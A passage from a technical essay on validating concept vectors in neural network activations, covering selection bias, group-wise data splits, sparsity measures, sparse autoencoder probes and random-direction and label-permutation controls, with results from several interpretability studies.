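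A correction makes the threshold fairer but doesn't remove the bias in the winning score. The best of 1,000 candidates was probably both good and lucky, so its accuracy on the pairs used to select it is too high on average. An unbiased estimate requires a second test set that had no role in fitting or selection. If the 11 worthless candidates that passed the first test are tested on ten fresh pairs with the same pass mark, on average only about 0.1 of them will pass again. The second set can be used this way only once, because a researcher who looks at its results, changes the vector and tests again is using it for selection.

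Choosing a layer or a cut-off is also a form of selection. Scherbakov and colleagues report their learning curves for each model at the layer with the highest median held-out AUC over 1,036 concepts. Because they chose one layer per model, luck on any one concept had little influence. Choosing a layer separately for each concept would have inflated the result.

### Keeping near-copies on one side of the split

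Held-out pairs are a weak test if they are near-copies of fitted ones. Suppose that a researcher writes ten sentence templates and fills each with 100 different names. A random split puts every template on both sides. Let δ be the difference vector of a fitted pair, and let δ + ε be that of a held-out pair made from the same template. The fit guarantees v · δ ≥ 1, so

v · (δ + ε) ≥ 1 + v · ε,

and the new pair comes out in the right order unless changing the name lowers the score gap by 1 or more. The vector can pass without having found anything that applies beyond the ten templates.

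The remedy is to put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the held-out set. For template data, the group is the template. For articles it may be the topic or the publisher, and for chess positions it should usually be the game, since successive positions differ by one move. The number of held-out groups also limits how much the test can show, because a thousand pairs from two unseen templates are closer to two independent tests than to a thousand.

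Both members of a contrast pair also belong on the same side of the split. If the positive story about a shipwreck is in the fitting data and the negative one is in the test data, v will point slightly toward "shipwreck". This raises the negative story's score and makes the vector look worse than it is, so leakage can bias a test in either direction.

Scherbakov and colleagues ran a large group-split test. For each of 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception, two language models together wrote 1,000 stories per pole, in five languages and ten genres. The team left out one language, genre or writing model at a time, computed a difference-of-means vector from the remaining stories, and used it to classify the omitted ones. They did this in three language models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. The figures below give the range of the three models' medians.

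| Left out | AUC on the omitted stories | Cosine with a vector from the omitted stories |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One writing model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

The omitted group's own vector hardly did better. With equal amounts of fitting data, the median difference in AUC was zero for languages and genres and at most 0.002 for writing models. These results are strong, particularly because AUC compares stories across different setups and not only within matched pairs. They show that the vectors do not depend on the phrases of one language or the habits of one writing model.

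The stories in all five languages come from the same prompt and the same short descriptions of each contrast, so the groups are less independent than they might seem. The team therefore searched 128,000 real chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text for high-scoring examples, and had another language model judge whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. Every contrast had at least one confirmed example in each model, and 1,025 to 1,030 contrasts, depending on the model, had at least 16. This shows that the vectors can detect their concepts in text written by people. It doesn't give an error rate, because the judge saw only the top-ranked candidates and nobody counted the examples the vectors missed.

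### Whether a second sample gives the same direction

When held-out accuracy is near 100 percent, it is too coarse to distinguish between good vectors. A split-half test provides a further check. The researcher divides the data into two halves, computes a vector from each and measures the angle between the two vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues did this with 500 stories per pole in each half. The median cosine over the 1,036 contrasts was 0.994 to 0.995, depending on the model, or an angle of about 6 degrees. With quarters of 250 stories per pole, the median was 0.988 to 0.990.

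A simple model explains these numbers. Suppose that each computed vector is the long-run vector plus random error, and that the squared length of the error is r/n times that of the long-run vector, where n is the number of stories per pole. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are nearly perpendicular, so the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + r/n).

The results for halves and quarters both imply an r of about 2.5 to 3, so the model fits well. The team's much lower cosines with 8 stories per pole imply an r of about 9 to 12.5, as do its cosines with 128 stories. The r is probably higher because those tests sampled the two poles separately, while the halves and quarters kept each story with its matched twin. If so, matching removed roughly three quarters of the random error, which is good evidence for using contrast pairs.

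Some concepts need far more data than others before their directions stabilise. Egoism versus altruism, truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation were among the slowest 5 percent in every model. Contrasts whose two poles use similar words tended to be slow. A small pilot can identify slow contrasts in advance, because held-out AUC from 8 stories per pole had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the stability of a contrast's direction. By 128 stories, most AUCs were close to 1 and the correlation had fallen to between 0.49 and 0.66.

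A cosine of 0.994 reflects only the error from sampling one pool of stories, and other choices change the direction more. When the team gave the models the same stories in different prompt formats, the average cosine between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.897 to 0.983. Changing the model that wrote the stories lowered it to about 0.87. Both halves also share the pool's confounds, so a vector for the wrong concept can be just as repeatable.

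### Which tokens carry the separation

A model produces one activation for each token, which is a piece of text or a patch of an image. To compare inputs, researchers have to combine each input's token scores into one number. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the activations over each story, leaving out the first 50 tokens. In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the way scores are combined can matter a great deal.

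The scores of tokens labelled as part of a concept overlapped heavily with those of tokens from inputs that lack it, and many tokens labelled "joy" scored no higher than ordinary ones. Only the highest-scoring tokens could be clearly distinguished from tokens in inputs without the concept. These were rare, but most inputs with the concept contained at least one.

Their detector uses only this top end. It sets a cut-off on a validation set so that a small share of the concept's own tokens lies above it, then reports the concept in any new input with at least one token above the cut-off. The team chose this share and the layer on the validation set and computed the final scores on separate test data. The table gives F1 scores for vectors from linear classifiers in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect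 score is 1.

| Dataset | Average over tokens | Best alternative | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (images) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| COCO (images) | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Sarcasm (text) | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| iSarcasm (text) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

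The best alternative was sometimes another way of reading the vector and sometimes directly asking the model whether the concept was present. The gain over the best alternative was 14 points on COCO and Pascal but only 1 point on CLEVR and iSarcasm. On iSarcasm, the best share of tokens was around 40 percent, which is too large to be an extreme tail. The claim that only the highest scores are reliable therefore fits some of these datasets but is too strong for others. The emotion vectors remained poor detectors with every method.

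The cut-off has to be high because an input has many chances to exceed it. If 2 percent of ordinary tokens lie above the cut-off, an input with 100 independent tokens would trigger the detector 87 percent of the time even if the concept were absent. For a false-alarm rate below 5 percent, no more than about 1 in 2,000 ordinary tokens can lie above the cut-off. Tokens in the same input are not independent, so the actual false-alarm rates would be lower, but longer inputs still tend to trigger the detector more often.

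A held-out score therefore depends on both the vector and the method used to read it. On COCO, averaging over tokens gave 0.55 and using the highest-scoring tokens gave 0.83, although both methods had the same set of concept vectors available. Averaging probably worked well for Scherbakov and colleagues because each of their stories was about its concept throughout. In a long document with only one sentence about the concept, averaging could hide it, and a researcher might reject a vector that works.

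## The case for sparsity, and what its measures show

The main argument for sparsity follows from Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. Every extra weight in a vector lets another property influence the score, as request length did in the politeness example.

A sparse vector is also easier to inspect. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for more than 100 features in seven language models, using linear classifiers that used at most k neurons. When k = 1, the classifier's errors give clues about what the neuron represents. If the neuron fires on all French text but also on much other text, it may respond to several unrelated things, or to something broader than French. If it fires on only some French text, it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns.

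Finally, Gurnee and colleagues argue that a classifier with few weights lacks the capacity to memorise its data, but a counting argument guarantees this only for extremely sparse vectors. With 50 contrast pairs, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible labellings, or ways to choose the positive member of each pair. In a layer with 16,384 units, a vector with one nonzero weight can produce at most 32,768 of them, because only the choice of unit and the sign matter. If a single unit orders all 50 pairs correctly, luck is a very poor explanation, even without held-out data. For two units, Cover's formula gives at most 100 labellings for each of 134 million possible choices, or about 1 in 84,000 of the total. For three units, the same upper limit exceeds the total number of labellings, so it no longer guarantees protection against overfitting.

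A concept vector's sparsity describes how few units it uses, not how rarely the concept occurs. A network might use one unit to record that White is to move, which is true of about half of all chess positions, and spread a rare mating pattern over every unit in the layer.

### Six measures of sparsity

In the table, aᵢ is the absolute value of the i-th weight, and d is the number of coordinates. Both vectors have length 1.

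| Measure | Formula | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) | Sparser when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of nonzeros | number of aᵢ above 0 | 1 | 4 | lower |
| L1 norm | Σaᵢ | 1 | 2 | lower |
| L1/L2 ratio | Σaᵢ / √(Σaᵢ²) | 1 | 2 | lower |
| Hoyer index | (√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1) | 1 | 0 | higher |
| Gini index | 1 − 2 Σₖ (aₖ / Σaᵢ) × (d − k + ½) / d, sizes sorted upwards | 0.75 | 0 | higher |
| Participation ratio | (Σaᵢ²)² / Σaᵢ⁴ | 1 | 4 | lower |

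The Gini index of a vector with d coordinates cannot exceed 1 − 1/d, so its maximum for four coordinates is 0.75. On all six measures, the first vector has the highest sparsity possible for four coordinates and the second has the lowest.

But the second vector is a rotation of the first. If R is a rotation, then (Rv) · (Rz) = v · z, so rotating the vector and the activations together leaves every score and every held-out result unchanged. The same rotation can change how sparse the vector is, so sparsity depends on the basis in which the vector is written.

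The basis also affects which vector the L1 method finds. Suppose a single pair has the difference vector (2, 1). With a margin of 1, the method returns (0.5, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, solve the problem there and rotate the answer back, we get (⅓, ⅓). The first vector correctly orders a new pair with the difference vector (1, −2), but the second orders it backwards. A difference of means doesn't depend on the basis in this way, since it rotates with the data.

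Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six properties, four of them from the economics of inequality:

- **Robin Hood:** moving weight from a larger coordinate to a smaller one lowers sparsity.
- **Scaling:** multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same amount to every weight lowers sparsity.
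- **Cloning:** joining a vector to a copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** making one weight ever larger raises sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding zeros raises sparsity.

Only the Gini index met all six. The L1 norm fails Scaling, which is why it needs a margin. The count of nonzeros fails Robin Hood, because (3, 1) and (2, 2) both score 2, and it counts a rounding error of 10⁻⁹ the same as any other weight. The L1/L2 ratio, the Hoyer index and the participation ratio all fail Cloning. The participation ratio can also fail Robin Hood. Changing (10, 2, 0) to (10, 1, 1) makes the weights more even, but the ratio falls from 1.08 to 1.04, which wrongly indicates a sparser vector.

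The Gini index, however, can mislead a researcher who wants to know how many units to inspect, because it depends on the width of the layer. A vector with m equal nonzero weights among d coordinates, and zeros elsewhere, has an index of 1 − m/d. One weight in a 64-unit layer scores 0.984, while 160 equal weights in a 16,384-unit layer score 0.990, so the second vector is rated sparser even though it has 160 times as many units to inspect. The participation ratio gives 1 and 160, which makes it the better summary for this purpose, preferably alongside the number of weights above a stated threshold.

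### When single neurons are sensible axes

A basis is privileged when some part of the network acts differently on its axes than on other directions. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, for example replacing negative values with zero. This turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. Since the function depends on the axes, Gurnee and colleagues argue that individual neurons after such a step are more likely to be meaningful.

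They see no similar reason to expect sparse vectors in a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Apart from some details of normalisation, rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the outputs unchanged. A vector that is sparse in the stream's raw coordinates would be a coincidence or a quirk of training. There may be more such quirks than one would expect from this argument. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares a training-free dictionary based on raw transformer dimensions with a learned one on four text classification datasets. With a single feature each, the raw dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.837 and the learned one 0.891.

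There is more reason to treat AlphaZero's neurons as a meaningful basis, because Schut and colleagues take activations after the nonlinearity. But the 16,384 units of layer 19 are 256 channels repeated over the 64 squares of the board. If a channel represents the same feature on every square, a concept that can appear anywhere may need up to 64 weights, and a penalty on total weight could favour a narrower version of the concept tied to a few squares.

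### Why the L1 method is sparse for any labels

The L1 method's sparsity is largely guaranteed in advance. If v satisfies N margin constraints and has more than N nonzero weights, then there is a nonzero vector u that uses only those coordinates and has a dot product of zero with all N difference vectors. Such a u exists because these conditions give N equations in more than N unknowns. Adding any multiple of u to v leaves every gap unchanged.

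We can now move v along u or against it, in whichever direction does not increase the L1 norm, until a nonzero weight reaches zero. The new vector satisfies the same constraints with one fewer nonzero weight. Repeating this step gives a best solution with at most N nonzero weights. In linear programming, such a solution is called a vertex, a corner of the region that the constraints allow.

This argument doesn't depend on the labels, so the limit also holds for random labels, as long as the constraints have a solution. Comparing a preferred line ten positions deep with five inferior lines gives the AlphaZero method up to 50 constraints. If the constraints include a margin, at least one optimal vector will use at most 50 of the 16,384 units (0.3 percent) and have a Gini index of at least 0.997, even if there is no concept to find.

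For static concepts, the limit on nonzero weights is lower than the number of inequalities. The 6,400 inequalities in the earlier example come from only 160 positions, so their difference vectors span at most 159 dimensions, and 159 nonzero weights are enough. The same reasoning applies to classifiers that add an L1 penalty to a measure of error on the fitted scores.

A count near the limit is therefore uninformative. A count far below it is better evidence, since one unit that orders 50 independent pairs would be remarkable. AlphaZero's layer 20 has only 64 units, so a limit of 159 does not guarantee sparsity there, and any sparsity would have to come from the data.

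### Comparing norms after swapping labels

The minimal L1 norm is more useful than the number of nonzero weights. If the concept shifts the same units in every pair, a vector can satisfy all the constraints with a little weight on those units. It needs more weight to meet the same margin when the labels are arbitrary, because the differences then point in conflicting directions.

Researchers can test this by swapping the positive and negative members of randomly chosen pairs, solving the problem again and recording the new norm. If b of B such rounds give a norm no larger than the original, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if none of 999 rounds does, the p-value is 0.001. In the earlier example with difference vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), the minimal norm is 0.5, and swapping the second pair raises it to 1.

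There is also a simple lower limit on the norm. Let δ̄ be the average difference vector. Averaging the constraints gives v · δ̄ ≥ 1, and v · δ̄ cannot exceed ‖v‖₁ times the largest entry of δ̄ in absolute value, so

‖v‖₁ ≥ 1 / maxᵢ |δ̄ᵢ|.

For example, 50 pairs in a layer of 16,384 units might have difference vectors whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, except for one unit that is always +1. With the true labels, that unit gives a norm of 1. After random swapping, the largest average of any unit, ignoring sign, is typically about 0.56, so the norm is at least about 1.8.

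The test does not depend on the scale of the activations, because they are the same in every round. But it needs enough independent pairs. Swapping the labels in every pair at once only reverses the sign of v, so five pairs have 16 distinct arrangements and the p-value cannot fall below 1/16. The test suits AlphaZero's discovered concepts poorly, because the comparisons for each concept share a single preferred line and are not independent. The test also does not rule out confounds. If polite requests were always longer, the true labels would give a small norm because of length.

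### Correlated units

The L1 method's choice of coordinates can be unstable. Suppose two units carry almost the same information, and every difference vector is (1.01, 1). The method puts all the weight on the first unit and returns about (0.99, 0). If another sample gives (1, 1.01), it returns about (0, 0.99). The two vectors are perpendicular, although they give nearly identical scores on the data. When the units match exactly, any split of the weight between them has the same L1 norm.

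A researcher can repeat the fit on resampled pairs and report how often each unit appears. If some fits select one unit and others select a second in its place, the researcher cannot distinguish the two from the data. Minimising the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, would instead split the weight almost equally between them, and the split would barely change between samples.

Whether the vector is sparse matters more when researchers amplify it. Amplifying the sparse version raises one unit but not the other unit that usually activates with it, a combination that may rarely occur in the network otherwise. A vector can therefore include only the units needed to detect a concept and still omit part of what happens in the network when the concept is present.

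### Learned features as axes

If single neurons respond to several concepts, researchers can look for better axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation a into a longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild the activation from it:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here σ is a nonlinear function that sets many features to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. In this setting, "sparse" means few features are active on any one input. Each feature's direction in activation space may well have nonzero weight on every neuron.

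*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that these axes are better. For each neuron or feature, it compares the distributions of activations across concepts, using a score that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for non-overlapping ones. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 text categories, the average score was 0.405 for neurons in Gemma-2-2B, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. SAEs also scored higher on the other four datasets.

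Part of this gain may be automatic. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any feature whose activations all come from one concept, and a feature that fires only a few times can easily meet that condition by chance. Their interventions are more convincing. They suppressed a concept and measured how much more accuracy fell on it than on other concepts. With two methods of partial suppression, this difference was larger for SAE features than for neurons in 38 and 40 of 40 comparisons, respectively. With complete suppression, it was larger in only 19 of 40.

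The sparsity penalty can also distort a concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" has an F1 score of 0.81 but does not fire on "short". A feature specific to "short" fires instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Removing that part of the direction eliminated the "short" feature's effect on the model's spelling answer.

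Training favours merged features because they can reconstruct the same activation with less total feature activation. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the model's activation on the word "short" is their sum. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs a total feature activation of 2 to reconstruct it. A single merged feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs it just as well with √2, or about 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature must then not fire on "short", because that would add the "starts with S" direction twice.

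Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but it absorbed the more general feature when one occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

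Absorption weakens the argument from minimality. In these axes, a complete vector for "starts with S" needs a weight on the general feature and on each specific feature that has absorbed part of it. A vector with a weight on only the general feature is sparser, but it fails on words covered by the specific features, such as "short". A held-out test will show these failures only if it includes such words.

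### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations. If SAE features are close to the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few of them should learn more from limited or noisy data than one trained on all the raw coordinates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose activations differed most between the two classes.

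To imitate a practitioner choosing among several methods, the team picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the resulting test scores. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score for 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes did not help on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. With deliberately corrupted labels, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

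They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not fire at all. Reducing sparsity improved performance, whether by allowing more features or by using SAEs with more features active at once.

SAE probes at first seemed to do better when they combined information from several tokens. When the team took each feature's highest value over the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to attend to. The team describes a sample of 60 datasets, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so a few datasets account for most of the change.

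An experiment on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, gives ambiguous support for sparse probes. A panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of a sample of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the panel more often than a 128-feature probe did, and logistic regression agreed least often. Fewer weights may have left less room to learn the wrong labels. But any classifier that departs from the original labels does better on sentences where those labels are wrong. All three were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the single feature must have lost roughly as much accuracy on the other sentences as it gained on the disputed ones.

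Inspecting the features was more clearly useful. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 and fired mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this confound by running the logistic regression probe over ordinary text and reading its highest-scoring tokens. Using SAE features took less work, partly because others had already described them.

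Later work mostly agrees. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data with known true features, supervised probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. The gap therefore does not come only from noisy language-model datasets. The comparison is demanding, because the probes had labels for every feature and SAEs learn without any. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new design clearly beat earlier SAEs on one benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets.

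Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on safety-relevant datasets, though their ordinary probes used only one token. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that such positive findings need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in features, pooling, classifiers and baselines. This is fair, but it supports an advantage for sparse probes only in particular settings.

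### Removing features from a concept vector

Sparse features might still help clean up a vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept only the k SAE features that differed most between positive and negative examples, rebuilt the activations from them and computed the concept vector from the result. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B towards or away from six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Their success rate is the share of 50 answers that match the target behaviour with steering, minus the share without it.

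Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best k for each behaviour. Their results are more mixed when averaged over the six behaviours at each fixed k.

| Vector | Original | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |
| Difference of means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

Denoising made the classifier's vector worse at every k. It improved the difference-of-means vector at three of the four settings, by 2 to 4 points. With 50 prompts per behaviour, chance can move a single rate by several points, so picking the best of the four settings would make a useless procedure look helpful.

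The denoised vector isn't very sparse either. Thousands of features can remain, and the method adds back whatever part of the original activation the SAE failed to reconstruct. In another experiment, amplifying the discarded features generally reduced steering success, which suggests that they can interfere with steering, but the experiment doesn't show that they interfere much at their normal strength.

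### Concepts in quiet directions

Another possible basis comes from a language model's unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final activation into a score for every token. The eigenvectors of that matrix's covariance are perpendicular axes, ordered from most to least variation among the token vectors. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) measured where 27 word-level concept vectors lie on these axes in 17 models.

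When the cumulative share of each vector's squared length was plotted against the cumulative share of variance, the average curve fell below the diagonal in all 17 models, which means the vectors are weighted towards low-variance directions. Comparing with the diagonal exaggerates this effect, because a few axes account for much of the variance, so even a random direction's curve tends to fall below it. In 13 of the 17 models, concept vectors were more heavily weighted towards low-variance directions than random directions were.

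Acharya and colleagues call the signed area between the curve and the diagonal the "Gini deviation", but it is not the Gini index and does not measure sparsity. A vector that lies entirely on the highest-variance axis is as sparse in this basis as one that lies entirely on the lowest-variance axis, yet their deviations have opposite signs.

The finding matters for researchers who simplify activations before searching for a concept. A common method keeps only the directions with the most variance, which may produce a short list of coordinates that misses much of the concept. The L1 method has a related bias toward units with large activations, because they can achieve the required gap with less weight. Rescaling every unit to the same variance before fitting removes that advantage but changes which vector counts as minimal.

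## The case for ruling out trivial directions first

A vector that orders 60 percent of new pairs correctly may be no better than a random direction. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 project on the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, tested directions for how pleasant a scenario is, using pairs of short scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other. Random directions ordered about 60 percent of the pairs correctly. A direction from logistic regression ordered about 83 percent correctly, which is 33 points above chance but only 23 points above a random direction.

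The project also built a direction without training data by subtracting the activation for the word "Hate" from the activation for "Love". This direction scored about 78 percent, only 5 points below the one found using nearly 7,000 labelled pairs.

The argument for comparing a concept vector with trivial directions first is that researchers can't interpret the other evidence without doing so. An accuracy is meaningful only relative to what a trivial direction would achieve, which is often not 50 percent. Sparsity needs a baseline too, since the L1 method returns sparse vectors even for random labels. Most of the comparisons take little extra work because they reuse the same data and code, and they can save a researcher from weeks of interpreting a vector that does no better than a random one.

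### Seven trivial explanations

Researchers don't agree on what "nontrivial" means. Some compare their vectors with random images, others with memorised words or untrained networks, and a vector can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. The table is ordered roughly from directions with no information to directions with information about the wrong thing.

| Trivial explanation | Control | What a pass leaves open |
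|---|---|---|
| The vector is empty | Report its length and count ties as failures | Any nonzero vector passes |
| The fit memorised the sample | Test on held-out groups; swap labels within pairs and refit | Confounds present in both sets |
| A random direction does as well | Score many random directions, oriented on training data | Whether other directions chosen for separation do as well |
| The vector follows the direction of greatest variance | Score the leading principal components | Irrelevant variation that is less dominant |
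| The architecture produces it without training | Repeat the search in an untrained copy of the network | What exactly training added |
| The vector tracks a surface feature of the input | Fit a classifier to length, word counts or the raw input | Surface features that nobody tried |
| The vector copies a known concept | Remove the known concept from the activations and retest | Known concepts missing from the list |

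The last row concerns concepts for which researchers already have a vector. Whether a concept is new to people is a separate question.

### Random directions

The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so the researcher chooses it using the training pairs, reversing the direction if it gets fewer than half of them right. Only then does the researcher score the held-out pairs. Choosing the sign on the held-out pairs would inflate the baseline. With ten test pairs, an uninformative direction that is reversed whenever it scores below half will average 62 percent. With about 4,800 test pairs, as in the utility dataset, the same mistake adds only about half a percentage point, so it can't explain the 60 percent.

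The shape of the data probably can. Suppose that the difference vectors have an average μ and an equal normal spread σ in each of d dimensions. The best direction then orders a share Φ(‖μ‖/σ) of new pairs correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A random direction with the right sign averages

½ + (1/π) arctan(‖μ‖ / (σ√d)).

If the best direction scores 83 percent, ‖μ‖/σ is about 0.95. Llama-2-7b has 4,096 dimensions, for which the formula gives 50.5 percent. To get 60 percent, d would have to be about 9. The model is crude, but it suggests that a few directions account for most of the variation between the pairs, and that almost any random direction picks up some of them.

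The most obvious of those directions is the first principal component, along which the activations vary most. The utility project included it as another baseline, because finding it requires no labels. If a concept vector matches the first principal component, the labels contributed little. The vector may still be correct, because the concept may well be the largest source of variation if the researcher built the dataset so that its examples differ mainly in that concept.

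The number of random directions should also match the number of vectors the researcher considered. If the candidate was the best of 1,000 vectors, the researcher should compare it with the best of 1,000 random directions, not with their average.

### How demanding is a random direction?

James Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* contains one of the larger comparisons with random directions. For 17 concepts in 29 language models, Henry computed a difference-of-means vector from about 250 contrast pairs. He then removed the vector from the activations and measured how much the separation between the two groups shrank, relative to the spread within them. The reduction averaged 66.3 percent for the concept vector and 0.07 percent for a random direction. In all 472 combinations of concept and model, the concept vector had a larger effect than each of ten random directions.

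The record is perfect partly because of which cases were included. Henry left out 21 other combinations because removing the concept vector had not reduced the separation at all. If those are counted as failures, the success rate is still about 96 percent.

However, simple algebra predicts most of this result. Let D = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference between the group means, and let u be D scaled to length 1. Removing u from every activation changes the difference to

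D − (u · D)u = 0.

The separation therefore disappears at the layer where the researcher computed u, even if the labels were random. Removing a random direction eliminates on average 1/d of the squared length of D, or between 0.02 and 0.2 percent for these models. Henry makes the same point about the random baseline and warns against reading the ratio of the two effects as an effect size, because the ratio grows with the model's width.

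The paper's ablation tests measure separation at the final layer, and the layers in between could restore what Henry removed, so the experiment isn't purely circular. It rules out the possibility that removing any direction at all would destroy the separation. But it doesn't show that the concept vector is better than other directions chosen to separate groups.

Gemma-2-2b shows how easy the control is to pass. Its concept vectors beat the random directions in every combination tested, yet Henry reports from a companion paper that removing a vector from this model left the concept as easy to decode as before, with scores of 0.948 before removal and 0.95 after. In GPT-2, removal lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64.

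The control also doesn't depend on the sign of the vector, since removing u and removing −u are the same operation. In Henry's original data, about 72 percent of the pairs for "exfiltration" had their labels reversed. A vector computed from them would have pointed roughly backwards and could still have passed the control. Henry has since corrected the labels.

A harder test would remove directions from the same procedure, such as differences of means computed after swapping labels, or the vectors for the other 16 concepts. If removing the "urgency" vector reduced the separation for "threat severity" almost as much as removing the "threat severity" vector did, the two vectors would probably measure much of the same thing.

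Elsewhere in the paper, Henry withdrew one of his claims after testing it against a better-matched control. He had proposed that the best layer for intervention is the one just after a concept's direction stops rotating. In a first comparison with layers chosen without this rule, the proposed layers did better in 361 of 382 cases. But he had removed directions at an average of 2.57 proposed layers and at only one control layer, which was also shallower on average. When he matched the number and depth of the layers, the proposed ones did better in 263 of 493 cases, which is no better than chance.

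### Swapping labels within pairs

A vector fitted to swapped labels goes through the fitting process, unlike a random direction. The earlier permutation test compared norms, but the same idea also works for accuracy. In each round, researchers swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs in both the training and held-out sets, repeat the whole fitting procedure, including any choice of layer or settings, and record held-out accuracy under the new labels. The p-value is again (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is now the number of the B rounds with accuracy at least as high as the true labels give. The added 1 counts the true labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero.

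Swapping only the training labels can lead the test to reject a perfect vector. Suppose every pair has the same difference vector δ. After some swaps in the training set, the difference of means is a positive or negative multiple of δ, so it gets either all of the held-out pairs right or all of them wrong. About half the rounds would score 100 percent, and p would be about 0.5. If the researcher also swaps the held-out labels, the rounds score around 50 percent, and with 50 held-out pairs almost none would match the true score of 100 percent.

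Pairs from the same template or chess game should swap together.

Like the test on norms, this one doesn't rule out confounds such as length. To rule out a confound, researchers can shuffle the labels only among examples that share the same value for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The control shuffles the success and failure labels only among states at the same position, so control probes can still benefit from knowing the position. All 50 of the main probes did better than their controls, with an average AUC gain of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

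### Random concepts in TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that a random set of images also produces a concept vector. Its method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), therefore includes a significance test.

TCAV measures whether a concept affects a network's classification, for example whether stripes make it more confident that an image shows a zebra. For each zebra image, the researcher calculates how the zebra output would change if the activation moved slightly along the concept vector v:

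S = ∇h · v,

where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. To test it, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, with the same concept images and a new batch of random images each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses.

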